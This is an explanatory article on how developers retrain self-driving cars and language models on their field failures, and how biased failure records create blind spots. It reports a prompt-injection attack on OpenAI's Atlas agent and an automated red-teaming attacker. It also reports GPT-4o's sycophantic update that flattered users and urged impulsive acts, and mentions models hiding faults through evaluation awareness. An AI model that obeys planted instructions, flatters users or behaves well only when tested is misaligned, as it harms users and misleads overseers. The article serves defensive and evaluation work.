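# Retraining AI systems on their field failures without creating new blind spots

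## How AI systems are retrained on their failures in use

Companies that run self-driving cars, robots and language models keep changing them after release, and much of the material for those changes comes from the systems' own mistakes. A field failure is a case in which a deployed system did something it should not have done, whether or not anyone was harmed. An incident is a failure, or a cluster of failures within one event, that someone has recorded so that engineers can study it. Developers also deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, usually before release, a practice called red-teaming. Developers everywhere follow much the same routine of collecting the failures, adding related data, retraining the system, releasing it and starting again. Engineers in the car industry call this cycle a data engine.

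### Tesla's data engine in 2021

The best-known public description of a data engine dates from June 2021, when Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, spoke at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Tesla has since rebuilt its driving software around a different design, but Karpathy described the steps in unusual detail. At the time, Tesla was removing radar from its cars and needed a neural network that could estimate the distance and speed of other objects from camera video alone.

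Tesla engineers trained a first version of the network on a starting dataset and installed it in customers' cars in "shadow mode". NVIDIA describes this as a mode in which the network makes predictions while the car drives but controls nothing. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), Tesla compared the new network's output with the older network's output, the radar readings and the driver's actions. A disagreement meant that at least one of them was wrong, but it did not show which.

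Tesla's cars could not send all their driving data to the company, so Tesla wrote triggers, which are rules or small models that select the moments of driving a car saves and sends. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports 221 triggers. Some fired when camera and radar readings did not match, and others fired at places engineers expected to be hard, such as the entrance to a tunnel. People devised the triggers by hand over about four months, so the triggers may miss failures that nobody anticipated.

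Each saved clip then needed correct labels. Tesla produced most of them automatically, outside the car, so it could use networks too large and slow for driving. These networks could run a clip backwards and forwards, using later frames to work out what was happening in earlier ones. Tesla checked the labels against radar readings, and people corrected the results.

Engineers turned each wrong prediction into a unit test, a small automatic check of the software, and added similar examples to the training data. A test like this is called a regression test when developers rerun it after every change to check that a past failure has not come back. The engineers then retrained the network, put it back into the cars in shadow mode, and repeated the process. Tesla completed seven rounds before the first release, and ended with one million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects,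 about 1.5 petabytes in all. Karpathy reported that the camera-only network made fewer false detections and missed fewer objects than the old combination of camera and radar. This is Tesla's own comparison with its earlier product, and it covers only object detection, which is one part of driving.

Tesla now uses one large network that takes in video and puts out steering and acceleration, but it has kept its data engine. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), an account by Karpathy's successor, lists triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. Tesla also replays old failures. In an example from *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), a car had passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver had taken over. Tesla ran newer software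 on a simulation made from a clip of the incident, and the car left more room. In release notes for a 2026 version of its Full Self-Driving software, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla attributes better handling of complicated traffic lights to training on hard examples from customers' cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports automating more of the cycle. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a second AI system, the Critic, that reviews driving logs and flags poor behaviour. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each flagged event, trains the driving model on it, and tests the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. A separate safety review comes before release. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, adds complaints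 and comments from riders and local communities as a source of cases. Neither post gives figures for how often a fix works.

### The same loop for language models

A language model has no second sensor, such as radar, to check its output against, so developers learn of its failures from users' complaints, findings published by outsiders, and red-teaming, which is increasingly automated. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) follows one cycle of finding failures and retraining from start to finish. Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can act as an agent, reading pages, clicking and typing on the user's behalf. The paper deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or an email and the agent treats that text as an instruction. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email tells the agent to send a letter of resignation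 to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the resignation letter instead.

To find many such cases, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The training used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning. The attacking model then revises the draft and can repeat the process several times. OpenAI reports that this method found strategies that appeared neither in its human red-teaming nor in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens of steps.

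To repair these failures, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore planted instructions and continue with the user's task. This training produced a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which OpenAI released to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also imitate new techniques it sees in real attacks and put them through the same process. By July 2026, the company had built an automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, into the training of its main models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model four months older, on a benchmark of direct prompt injections (The Hacker News, 2026).

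In Atlas the failure became a reinforcement-learning task, a situation for the model to replay and be scored on. A developer could instead write the reply the model should have given and train on it as an example, or collect preference data, which are judgments that one reply is better than another, and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. OpenAI said in 2025 that it ordinarily updates ChatGPT with a mixture of these methods. It first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

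Each form of feedback carries different information. An example answer shows what to do in one case, while a thumbs-down from a user shows that something was wrong, but not what. OpenAI encountered this problem in a 2025 update of GPT-4o, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that OpenAI withdrew the update.

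This case also differs from the car's because attackers adapt to software updates and tunnels don't. Attackers study the latest release for weaknesses, and each repair gives them a reason to try something else, so the repair itself changes the mix of situations the model encounters. OpenAI expects this, and says in the Atlas post that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

### Four kinds of repair

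Retraining is only one way to respond to a failure. A repair, in the broad sense, is any change a developer makes in response, and there are four main kinds.

A developer can change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Tesla's seven rounds and the new Atlas checkpoint were repairs of this kind. Only this kind of repair can teach the model something, but its effects are the hardest to confine because the model uses the same weights for every input. Training on roadworks may alter how a car behaves on an empty highway. A case that the old model handled correctly and the updated model gets wrong is called a negative flip.

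An external filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. Waymo's cars carry a separate system that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and stops those that break a limit or risk a collision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had built systems to detect and block campaigns of attacks on Atlas. Even when a filter works, the fault remains in the model. One advantage of this is that a developer who logs what the filter stops can still see how often the fault occurs.

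Program rules are instructions that people write by hand, such as a minimum distance from a stopped school bus. Changing a rule has a predictable effect in the cases it covers and no effect in others. For language models, OpenAI mentions placing safety instructions in the model's context, the text it reads before it acts. An engineer can edit these instructions as easily as a rule, but the model may not follow them, and a prompt injection is an attempt to make the model disregard them.

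Finally, a developer can narrow the system's operating limits so that it no longer enters the situation in which it fails. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts and so can expose less information. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that, in Tesla's newest release, a car with a bicycle rack on the back will still drive itself but will not reverse into a parking space at the end of the trip.

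Evidence about one kind of repair may not hold for another. An experiment showing that retraining carries over to new cases does not apply to filters, which can succeed without any improvement in the model. Companies often combine repairs in ways that make their effects impossible to separate. The Atlas update combined a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it, so a later fall in successful attacks could be due to either.

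### The failure rate as a sum

Whether a repair helped overall depends on more than the case that prompted it. Suppose that the system's use divides into situations, numbered by *i*. Let *p_i* be how often situation *i* occurs, as a share of all use, and *f_i* the chance that the system fails in it. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ p_i × f_i

or in words: multiply each situation's frequency by its chance of failure, and add up the results.

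A hypothetical self-driving car drives 90% of its miles on highways, 9% on city streets and 1% through roadworks. It handles roadworks badly, so the developer trains it on clips of cones and barriers. This fixes the problem, but the car now also brakes occasionally for harmless orange objects elsewhere.

| Situation | Share of miles | Failures per million miles in that situation, before | After | Contribution to F, before | After |
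|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.90 | 10 | 25 | 9.0 | 22.5 |
| City streets | 0.09 | 100 | 150 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| Roadworks | 0.01 | 2,000 | 500 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| All driving | 1.00 | | | 38.0 | 41.0 |

Failures at roadworks fall by three quarters, and the car as a whole gets slightly worse. The damage is also hard to see. In 100,000 miles of highway testing, the developer should expect one failure from the old version and two or three from the new one, a difference that could easily be luck. (The sum also counts a scraped bumper and a death alike. A developer who cares about harm would weight each term by severity.)

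In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy calls this the "whack-a-mole problem", and his remedy is to train one sufficiently large model on all the data together. Another difficulty is that repairing failures one at a time may not keep up with a long list of rare ones.

A test set that is good for finding faults can give a misleading failure rate. Most randomly chosen driving is dull highway driving, as Elluswamy points out, so Tesla builds balanced test sets in which rare situations have a larger share. For the same invented car, if each of the three situations made up a third of the test, the measured rate would drop from about 703 failures per million miles to 225, while the rate on the road went up. To estimate the road rate from the test results, the developer has to weight each situation by how often it occurs in real driving.

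Narrower limits change the other factor. If the car avoided roadworks and drove its remaining miles in the same proportions, F would fall from 38 to about 18 without any retraining. The model would be no better, and the old rate would return as soon as the developer lifted the limit.

Two overall failure rates are comparable only if they come from a similar mix of situations. In its *Article 39* dashboard, a submission to European regulators, Tesla separates its crash rates by road type but acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity, and that drivers choose when to switch the system on. The 25-fold improvement in critical interventions that Tesla advertised with its November 2026 release is even harder to interpret because, as Nedelea noted, the company gave neither the starting figure nor the conditions.

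### Gaps in the model and gaps in the tests

A large *f_i* is a gap in the model, meaning that the system handles some situation badly. A gap in the tests means that the developer has no sound measurement of *f_i*, perhaps because nobody has listed the situation. A known fault that engineers have not yet fixed is a gap in the model but not in the tests. When both gaps occur together, they create a blind spot, a kind of failure that the developer's data and tests do not reveal.

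Retraining on known failures can hide a fault without fixing it. Suppose a developer has fifty clips of a self-driving car failing at roadworks, trains the system on all of them, and finds that it now passes all fifty. The system may have learned to deal with roadworks, or it may have learned only those clips. If the developer has no other roadworks tests, it can't tell which happened, and it has lost the evidence that something was wrong. The usual protection is a held-out test, made of cases that the developer has kept out of both training and design decisions.

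Separate checkers also help if they are independent of the model they check. Waymo presents its Critic as a guard against the driving model "grading its own homework", but says that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that foundation model errs on some kind of scene, all three may make the same error, and the Critic might then approve a faulty fix. The safety review still follows, but this risk is a reason to ask how much of a company's testing is independent of the system being tested.

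A better score on the failures that prompted a repair does not rule out three problems. The repair may not carry over to the rest of the failure family, meaning all the situations in which the system fails for the same underlying cause, however different they look. It may fit only the salient cases, the ones striking enough for someone to record, while other failures stay at the same level or increase. It may also hide a fault from later tests. With language models, this can happen through evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is probably being tested and behaves well for that reason. Repeating the same test cannot distinguish a cured fault from a hidden one, because the system passes in both cases.

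## Which failures are recorded and chosen for training

A failure can enter a training set only if a person or software notices it and saves it. Developers never see all the failures of a system in wide use. They see the ones that set off an alarm or annoyed somebody, and choose among those. The failures they miss or leave out are absent from the training data and from any tests they build from the same records.

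### Signals of failure and what they miss

When a car has a human driver, the most direct sign of trouble is a takeover, in which the driver grabs the wheel or brakes. This signal depends on the driver's attention. Someone who is looking at a phone or doesn't realise that the car has misread a speed limit won't take over. Some takeovers have nothing to do with a failure, such as when the driver wants to stop for coffee. Driverless taxis don't produce this signal because they have no driver.

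Shadow mode adds cases where a silent model disagrees with the driver, but it records nothing when both make the same mistake. It also can't show what the model's choice would have led to, since the car follows the driver. A steering error that would have grown over ten seconds appears only as a small initial deviation.

Developers can also save cases in which a model has low confidence in its output. This misses high-confidence errors, which may be more dangerous because a system that slows down or requests help when its confidence is low won't do so when it makes them.

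Crashes are much harder to overlook, and the car's sensors usually capture them well. But most bad driving doesn't cause a crash. A car may cut across a lane a hundred times and hit something only once, and a crash log would then leave out ninety-nine near misses with the same cause.

For language models, the easiest signal to collect is the user's rating, but users seldom give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant, Cider Chat, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The study instead inferred satisfaction from what users typed next, which was possible in about 67% of conversations. The rest had only one user message, so this method misses users who left after one bad answer.

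To report a bad answer, a user also has to recognize that it is bad. *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists difficulty in verifying answers among four barriers to useful feedback. Some harmful answers also please the people who get them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely observe what users did afterwards. They found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In separate data from users who had given feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. Thumbs-down ratings are therefore a poor place to look for this fault.

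Written complaints contain more detail than ratings, but they come from people who know where to complain and think it is worth the trouble. Ratings also leave out people who are harmed but aren't customers, such as a cyclist whom a robotaxi forces off the road.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, as when a school district's cameras recorded Waymo cars committing school-bus violations. Public databases of AI incidents collect such cases more broadly, mostly from the press. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), they therefore miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents,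 warns that its counts depend on who publishes, so companies with good disclosure programmes look worse. Reports also seldom mention safeguards that worked.

### How Tesla's trigger classifier works

Tesla's triggers for difficult scenes, such as tunnels, need no failure signal. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a European patent that Tesla first filed for in the United States in 2018, explains how to build one. A patent covers what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what its cars run today. The method goes like this:

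1. Engineers choose something the driving network handles badly, such as tunnel exits, and collect a small set of images with and without it. The patent mentions sets of 100 to 1,000 examples.
2. They run the images through a copy of the driving network and take the output of an intermediate layer, for instance the second to last. A network processes an image in stages, called layers, and each layer puts out a list of numbers. The intermediate lists hold more information about the scene than the final output.
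3. They train a small classifier on these lists. In a simple version it has one weight for each number, plus a constant, so a layer with 1,024 outputs needs 1,024 weights. The result is a score between −1 (no tunnel exit) and +1 (tunnel exit).
4. They set a threshold, such as 0.5, and any further conditions. A trigger might save images only at dawn and dusk, or at most once every 30 minutes to avoid near-duplicates.
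5. Tesla sends the classifier to its cars wirelessly, without changing the driving software. The driving network already processes every image, so scoring adds little work. If the score passes the threshold and the conditions hold, the car uploads the images along with details such as its location and speed.
6. People, or a highly accurate model, check that the images really show tunnel exits and label them. Once Tesla has retrained the driving network, engineers also train new triggers, because the old ones fit only the old network's layers.

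A trigger of this kind saves data from tunnel exits whether or not the network misread them, so it can catch failures that no driver noticed. But someone must first think to look for tunnel exits. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an account of another Tesla data search, begins with engineers who already knew that Autopilot had trouble with partly hidden stop signs.

Karpathy acknowledges that a classifier trained on so few examples may miss an object seen from certain angles. His remedy is to have Tesla's server tell every car near a spot to upload images, regardless of score, once enough cars have flagged something there. This recovers missed views of an object that some cars recognised, but not an object that none of them did. The classifier is also limited by the driving network, because it works from numbers that network computes. If those numbers are the same with or without a fallen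 cable on the road, no choice of classifier weights will separate the two cases.

In some versions of the method, engineers also divide the uploaded images between the training set and the validation set used to check the retrained network. Any view the trigger misses is then absent from both sets, so the network can pass validation while still failing on that view.

### Adding the chance of detection to the sum

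The failure-rate sum given earlier multiplies *p_i*, how often a situation occurs, by *f_i*, the chance that the system fails in it. To get from failures to records, add *d_i*, the chance that at least one signal catches a failure in that situation. Over *N* trips, the expected number of records is

R_i = N × p_i × f_i × d_i

A hypothetical robotaxi company's cars sometimes brake hard for drifting plastic bags and sometimes pass too close to cyclists. Over 10 million trips, the cars encounter each situation 1,000 times and fail 10% of the time, so each fault causes 100 failures. Riders feel the hard braking and complain, so the company detects 90 of the 100 braking failures. Few riders notice when the car passes too close to a cyclist, so the company detects only 5 of those 100 failures.

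The company ends up with 90 records of braking and 5 of close passes, so close passes make up only about 5% of the data even though they account for half the failures. An engineer reading the log would reasonably conclude that plastic bags are the main problem.

If the company knew the detection chances, it could weight each record by 1/*d_i*. The 90 braking records would count as 90/0.9 = 100 failures and the 5 close passes as 5/0.05 = 100, both correct. But a wrong *d_i* would make the estimate wrong. If the company believed it caught 10% of close passes, it would estimate 50. Chance also affects the estimate, since three close-pass records instead of five would give 60 and seven would give 140. Weighting can't recover failures whose *d_i* is zero, because they leave no records to weight.

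Weighting corrects the count better than it corrects the training data, because five clips that each count twenty times still show only five cyclists on five streets.

The formula also makes versions harder to compare. Records of a fault will halve if the car fails half as often, or if riders get used to the fault and complain half as often.

The obvious way to measure *d_i* is to review randomly chosen trips, whether or not any signal fired, and see what share of the failures the signals caught. For rare faults, this takes a very large sample. In the example, 100,000 random trips would contain about one close pass.

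### Estimating what two reporting channels both missed

A cheaper method estimates how many failures went unrecorded by comparing two channels that collect failures separately. Suppose a company's own triggers find 40 failures of some kind, riders report 24, and 12 appear on both lists. Riders therefore reported 30% of the failures that the triggers found. If the two channels are independent, riders should also have reported about 30% of all the failures, so the total is about 24 / 0.30 = 80. The two lists together contain 40 + 24 − 12 = 52 different failures, which leaves about 28 that nobody recorded.

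Statisticians call this capture-recapture, after a way of counting wild animals. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives the missing number as *bc/a*, where *a* is the number of cases on both lists, *b* is the number on only the first, and *c* is the number on only the second. Here that is 28 × 12 / 12 = 28.

Public-health researchers often use the method, which can reveal large gaps in records. In Bamako, Mali, *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* estimated twice as many road-crash victims as the police reported and four times as many as health facilities reported. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* combined official death records with a list based on news reports, much as an AI developer might combine its internal log with a public incident database.

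The weak point is the assumption that the channels record failures independently. One channel may alert the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives the example of a doctor who records a death as work-related because the police and labour inspectors already know of it. Perhaps more often, the same failures are conspicuous to everyone. Both effects increase the overlap between the lists, so fewer cases appear to be missing.

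Suppose 100 failures actually occurred, 20 loud and 80 quiet. Each channel records 80% of the loud ones and 10% of the quiet ones, and the channels are independent within each group.

| Failures | True number | Expected in each channel | Expected in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 20 |
| Quiet | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| All, without separating them | 100 | 24 | 13.6 | 42 |

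The company would estimate 42 failures when there are 100. Estimating loud and quiet failures separately corrects this undercount in principle, but so few quiet failures would be on both lists that the estimate would vary widely by chance. The company would also need to know which features make a failure loud.

Channels can also depend on each other in the opposite way. If support staff settle a complaint quickly, the customer may never go to a journalist, which shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high. You can't tell from two lists alone which kind of dependence is present. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. In Bohol, the researchers found that two official registers were highly interdependent and merged them before comparing them with church records. A developer could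 likewise merge ratings and support tickets, which come from the same users.

Errors in matching records between the lists also distort the estimate. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* found that the criteria for deciding whether two records described the same death affected its results far more than dependence between the lists did. In the robotaxi example, overlooking 4 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 80 to 120. AI incidents are hard to match because news coverage can stretch over months, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's incident monitor can split one incident across several entries. With careful matching, an estimate from two channels is best read as a minimum, since conspicuous failures tend to reach both. Estimating how many types of failure remain unseen requires other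 statistical methods.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Biased records do the most damage when a developer trains on them and then uses the same kind of record to check the result. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with the GPT-4o update mentioned earlier, which it had trained partly on users' ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

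OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test material, generally looked good before release. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other things, so the company was judging the model partly by the reaction it had trained the model to produce.

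No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some of them worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on good quantitative results over these impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

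In its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer one on 2 May, it added that the update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither post includes a test with only the rating signal removed, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

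OpenAI also said that problems such as deception, hallucination or a bad personality could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, would give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers could try a model early. The sycophancy tests cover the fault OpenAI had just found. Hands-on testing is probably more useful for faults nobody has identified yet, since it was the only check before release that had detected a problem.

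### Severity, publicity and legal exposure

Developers usually have more recorded failures than they can investigate, and the choice among them isn't purely technical. Electrek (2024) summarised a Business Insider investigation based on accounts from more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one of them anonymous. They said Tesla meticulously scrutinised clips from Elon Musk's cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers. If so, the software may have improved most on the routes the public was most likely to see on video, and those videos would have been a poor guide to how it drove elsewhere.

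Legal exposure has a similar effect. A company has stronger reasons to investigate a failure that could lead to a lawsuit or a recall than one that only irritates people. Lawyers may also discourage engineers from recording faults that could later come up in court. Disclosure rules don't necessarily make up for these missing records. *Whose Risks Count?* compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and could match them only by type of risk. A match means that the company had disclosed that kind of risk, but is little evidence that it had described the incident properly.

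Developers still have good reason to put severe failures first. If they gave every record equal weight, they would spend most of their effort on minor failures. Weighting the failure-rate sum by severity can reverse these priorities. Suppose one serious injury counts as much as 1,000 scraped bumpers. Then, over 10 million trips, a fault that causes one such injury deserves ten times the attention of a fault that causes 100 scrapes. Severe failures also tend to leave better evidence, which makes their causes easier to find.

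The problem comes from ranking failures by actual rather than possible harm. Whether a close pass kills a cyclist may depend on a few centimetres, and the harmless passes can reveal the same fault much earlier. Ranking by possible harm would put these passes near the top, but it would still include only the recorded ones, which are 5 out of 100 in the robotaxi example.

### Hard cases that are mislabelled or unlearnable

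Active learning aims to train a model efficiently by using its own outputs to decide which examples people should label next, such as those it finds hardest. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight such methods on models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did no better than choosing examples at random, and some did worse.

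The result came from which examples the methods picked. The models could not learn between 25% and 30% of the examples, such as questions that required reading text in the picture or had several correct answers. The models' predictions on these examples were uncertain and stayed uncertain after training, so the methods kept selecting more of them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly examples of this kind, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Current models read text in pictures easily, but a question with several correct answers and only one accepted label is still as unlearnable as it was in 2021.

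Wrong labels are overrepresented among a model's apparent failures because a right answer to a mislabelled case is counted as a failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are mislabelled and a model answers 95% of the other 950 correctly. It gets about 48 of those wrong and appears to fail on about as many of the mislabelled cases, so about half of its apparent failures are label errors. If the model improves to 99%, that share rises to about 84%, so apparent failures become less reliable evidence of real mistakes as a model improves.

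A model can be recorded as failing because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that experts had already screened for flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed, and training a model on those failures would teach it to guess names.

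Its replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests so thin that an incomplete solution passes, which hides a real failure rather than recording a false one. Reviewing only the cases that a model fails would miss these tasks. OpenAI found them by using software to examine the tasks, the tests and the model's attempts together, and then giving each suspicious task to five engineers. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200.

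## Finding the cause and building a training set from one incident

The record of a failure shows one scene and one wrong action, but not which features of the scene contributed to the error. Engineers therefore can't tell from the record alone what else belongs in the training set. They first reproduce the failure, propose causes, and test them by changing one factor at a time. They then decide which situations the repair should cover and gather or generate examples of them. They also need counterexamples, which are similar situations where the system should behave as it did before.

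### A car that hits a parked fire engine

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a fire engine at night. The fire engine is partly in the lane with its lights flashing, and the car brakes too late and hits it. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and run it 20 times with small differences in timing and sensor noise. The car hits the fire engine in 12 runs. If the engineers change something in the scene and run it another 20 times, a drop to 10 collisions may be luck, but a drop to zero probably means that what they changed contributed to the crash.

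Rerunning the scene unchanged is an important step that is easy to skip. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked 13 language models to diagnose 62 failed runs by AI agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. For each run, a model named one step and a replacement action. The benchmark restored the run to that step, then let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from the original. It scored the diagnosis by the difference in success rates.

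Agents often recovered without any help. When the benchmark replayed the original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, recoveries like these would have been credited to the diagnosis. In one run, most models rewrote an email, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five instead of once. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent's successes fell from three out of five to none. The best model raised success by 51 points on average, but its lead over the others could be chance. Even when a replacement works, the first mistake may have come earlier, because the result shows only that the run could still be rescued at that step.

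Three causes could explain the fire-engine crash. The car may fail to detect the engine under the flashing lights, it may wrongly predict that the engine will drive off, or its planner (the part that chooses the path) may give more weight to a lesser hazard, such as a pedestrian on the far pavement. If the car has separate modules for detection, prediction and planning, engineers can give each module correct inputs and see which correction stops the crashes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) uses this technique to find which objects affect a car's path, by passing a simulator's true object data straight to the planning modules.

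| Suspected cause | Change that stops the crashes | Data or other repair | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detection under flashing lights | Giving the car the engine's true position | Many kinds of vehicle with flashing lights, mostly in the dark | Flashing lights reflected in windows, with a clear lane |
| Wrong prediction that the engine will move | Also giving it the engine's true future path | Emergency vehicles that stay parked, labelled with what they did next | Engines that do pull out |
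| Planner ranks hazards badly | Neither, since the car crashes even with correct inputs | A corrected setting if people wrote the ranking by hand, or scenes with several hazards if the planner learned it | Scenes in which the other hazard is more urgent |

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example of the detection problem. The researchers filmed a car fitted with emergency lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. With the lights off, the four object detectors they tested recognised the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4 in three of the four. The effect appeared mainly in the dark. Sixteen crashes of Teslas into parked emergency vehicles prompted the study, but the researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, so their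 result shows only a possible cause of those crashes.

A 2023 crash in San Francisco was closer to the prediction problem, although that fire engine was moving. A robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, collided with it at a junction. Cruise's local manager said the car had identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*, Cruise said the difficulty was working out the path of the engine, which had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. If that account is right, training on more pictures of fire engines would have helped little.

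Changing one factor at a time can miss causes. If the detector fails only when it is dark and the lights are flashing, engineers who start from a daytime scene and switch on the lights will conclude that the lights are harmless, so they have to start from the scene that failed. Removing one factor at a time can also miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects from a simulated scene one at a time and measures how the driving changes. If two approaching cars would each force a stop, removing either one changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling* starts from an empty road and adds each object separately, which shows that both cars matter.

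A car run by a single large network, as Tesla's current cars are, may have no clean point where engineers can insert a correct detection, so they have to rely on changing the scene. Language-model agents allow finer control. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a given decision fixed and changes only the text the agent sees at that point, because a full rerun may turn out differently for unrelated reasons.

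Once the tests point to a cause, engineers can choose the scope of the repair. For a detection fault, "parked fire engines" would be too narrow, because tow trucks and police cars have flashing lights too. For a prediction fault, it would leave out moving engines. (Engineers can also map failures onto the full range of conditions a system must handle, which is more useful for estimating what remains.)

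### Testing causes on a compressed robot policy

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) follows one failure through most of these steps. The failure occurred in a policy, the network that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Jia had compressed an existing 12-layer policy, the "teacher", into an 8-layer "student" with 86% as many parameters. On 600 recorded movements that neither policy had trained on, the student scored almost exactly as well as the teacher. Jia then had each policy control a simulated arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the student in none.

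In a closely recorded set of 24 attempts, the student moved the aubergine in 18 and grasped it in 11, but never got it to the basket. The teacher did each of the first two steps in 20. In four matched attempts, the student commanded less upward movement than the teacher, particularly towards the end, which suggested that the arm was not lifting enough. Jia tested this and other explanations with five interventions.

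| Intervention | Explanation tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 more training steps on the same data | Too little training | 0 of 24 |
| Adding recorded data from the task's own domain | Too little data of this kind | 0 of 24 |
| Adding a constant upward correction, in six sizes | A fixed downward bias | At most 1 of 36 for any size |
| Setting a minimum for vertical commands after the gripper closes | The downward drift itself | 0 and 2 of 36 at two settings |
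| Replacing half the training data with the teacher's successful runs in the same simulator | Poor responses to situations met in use | 18 of 36 |

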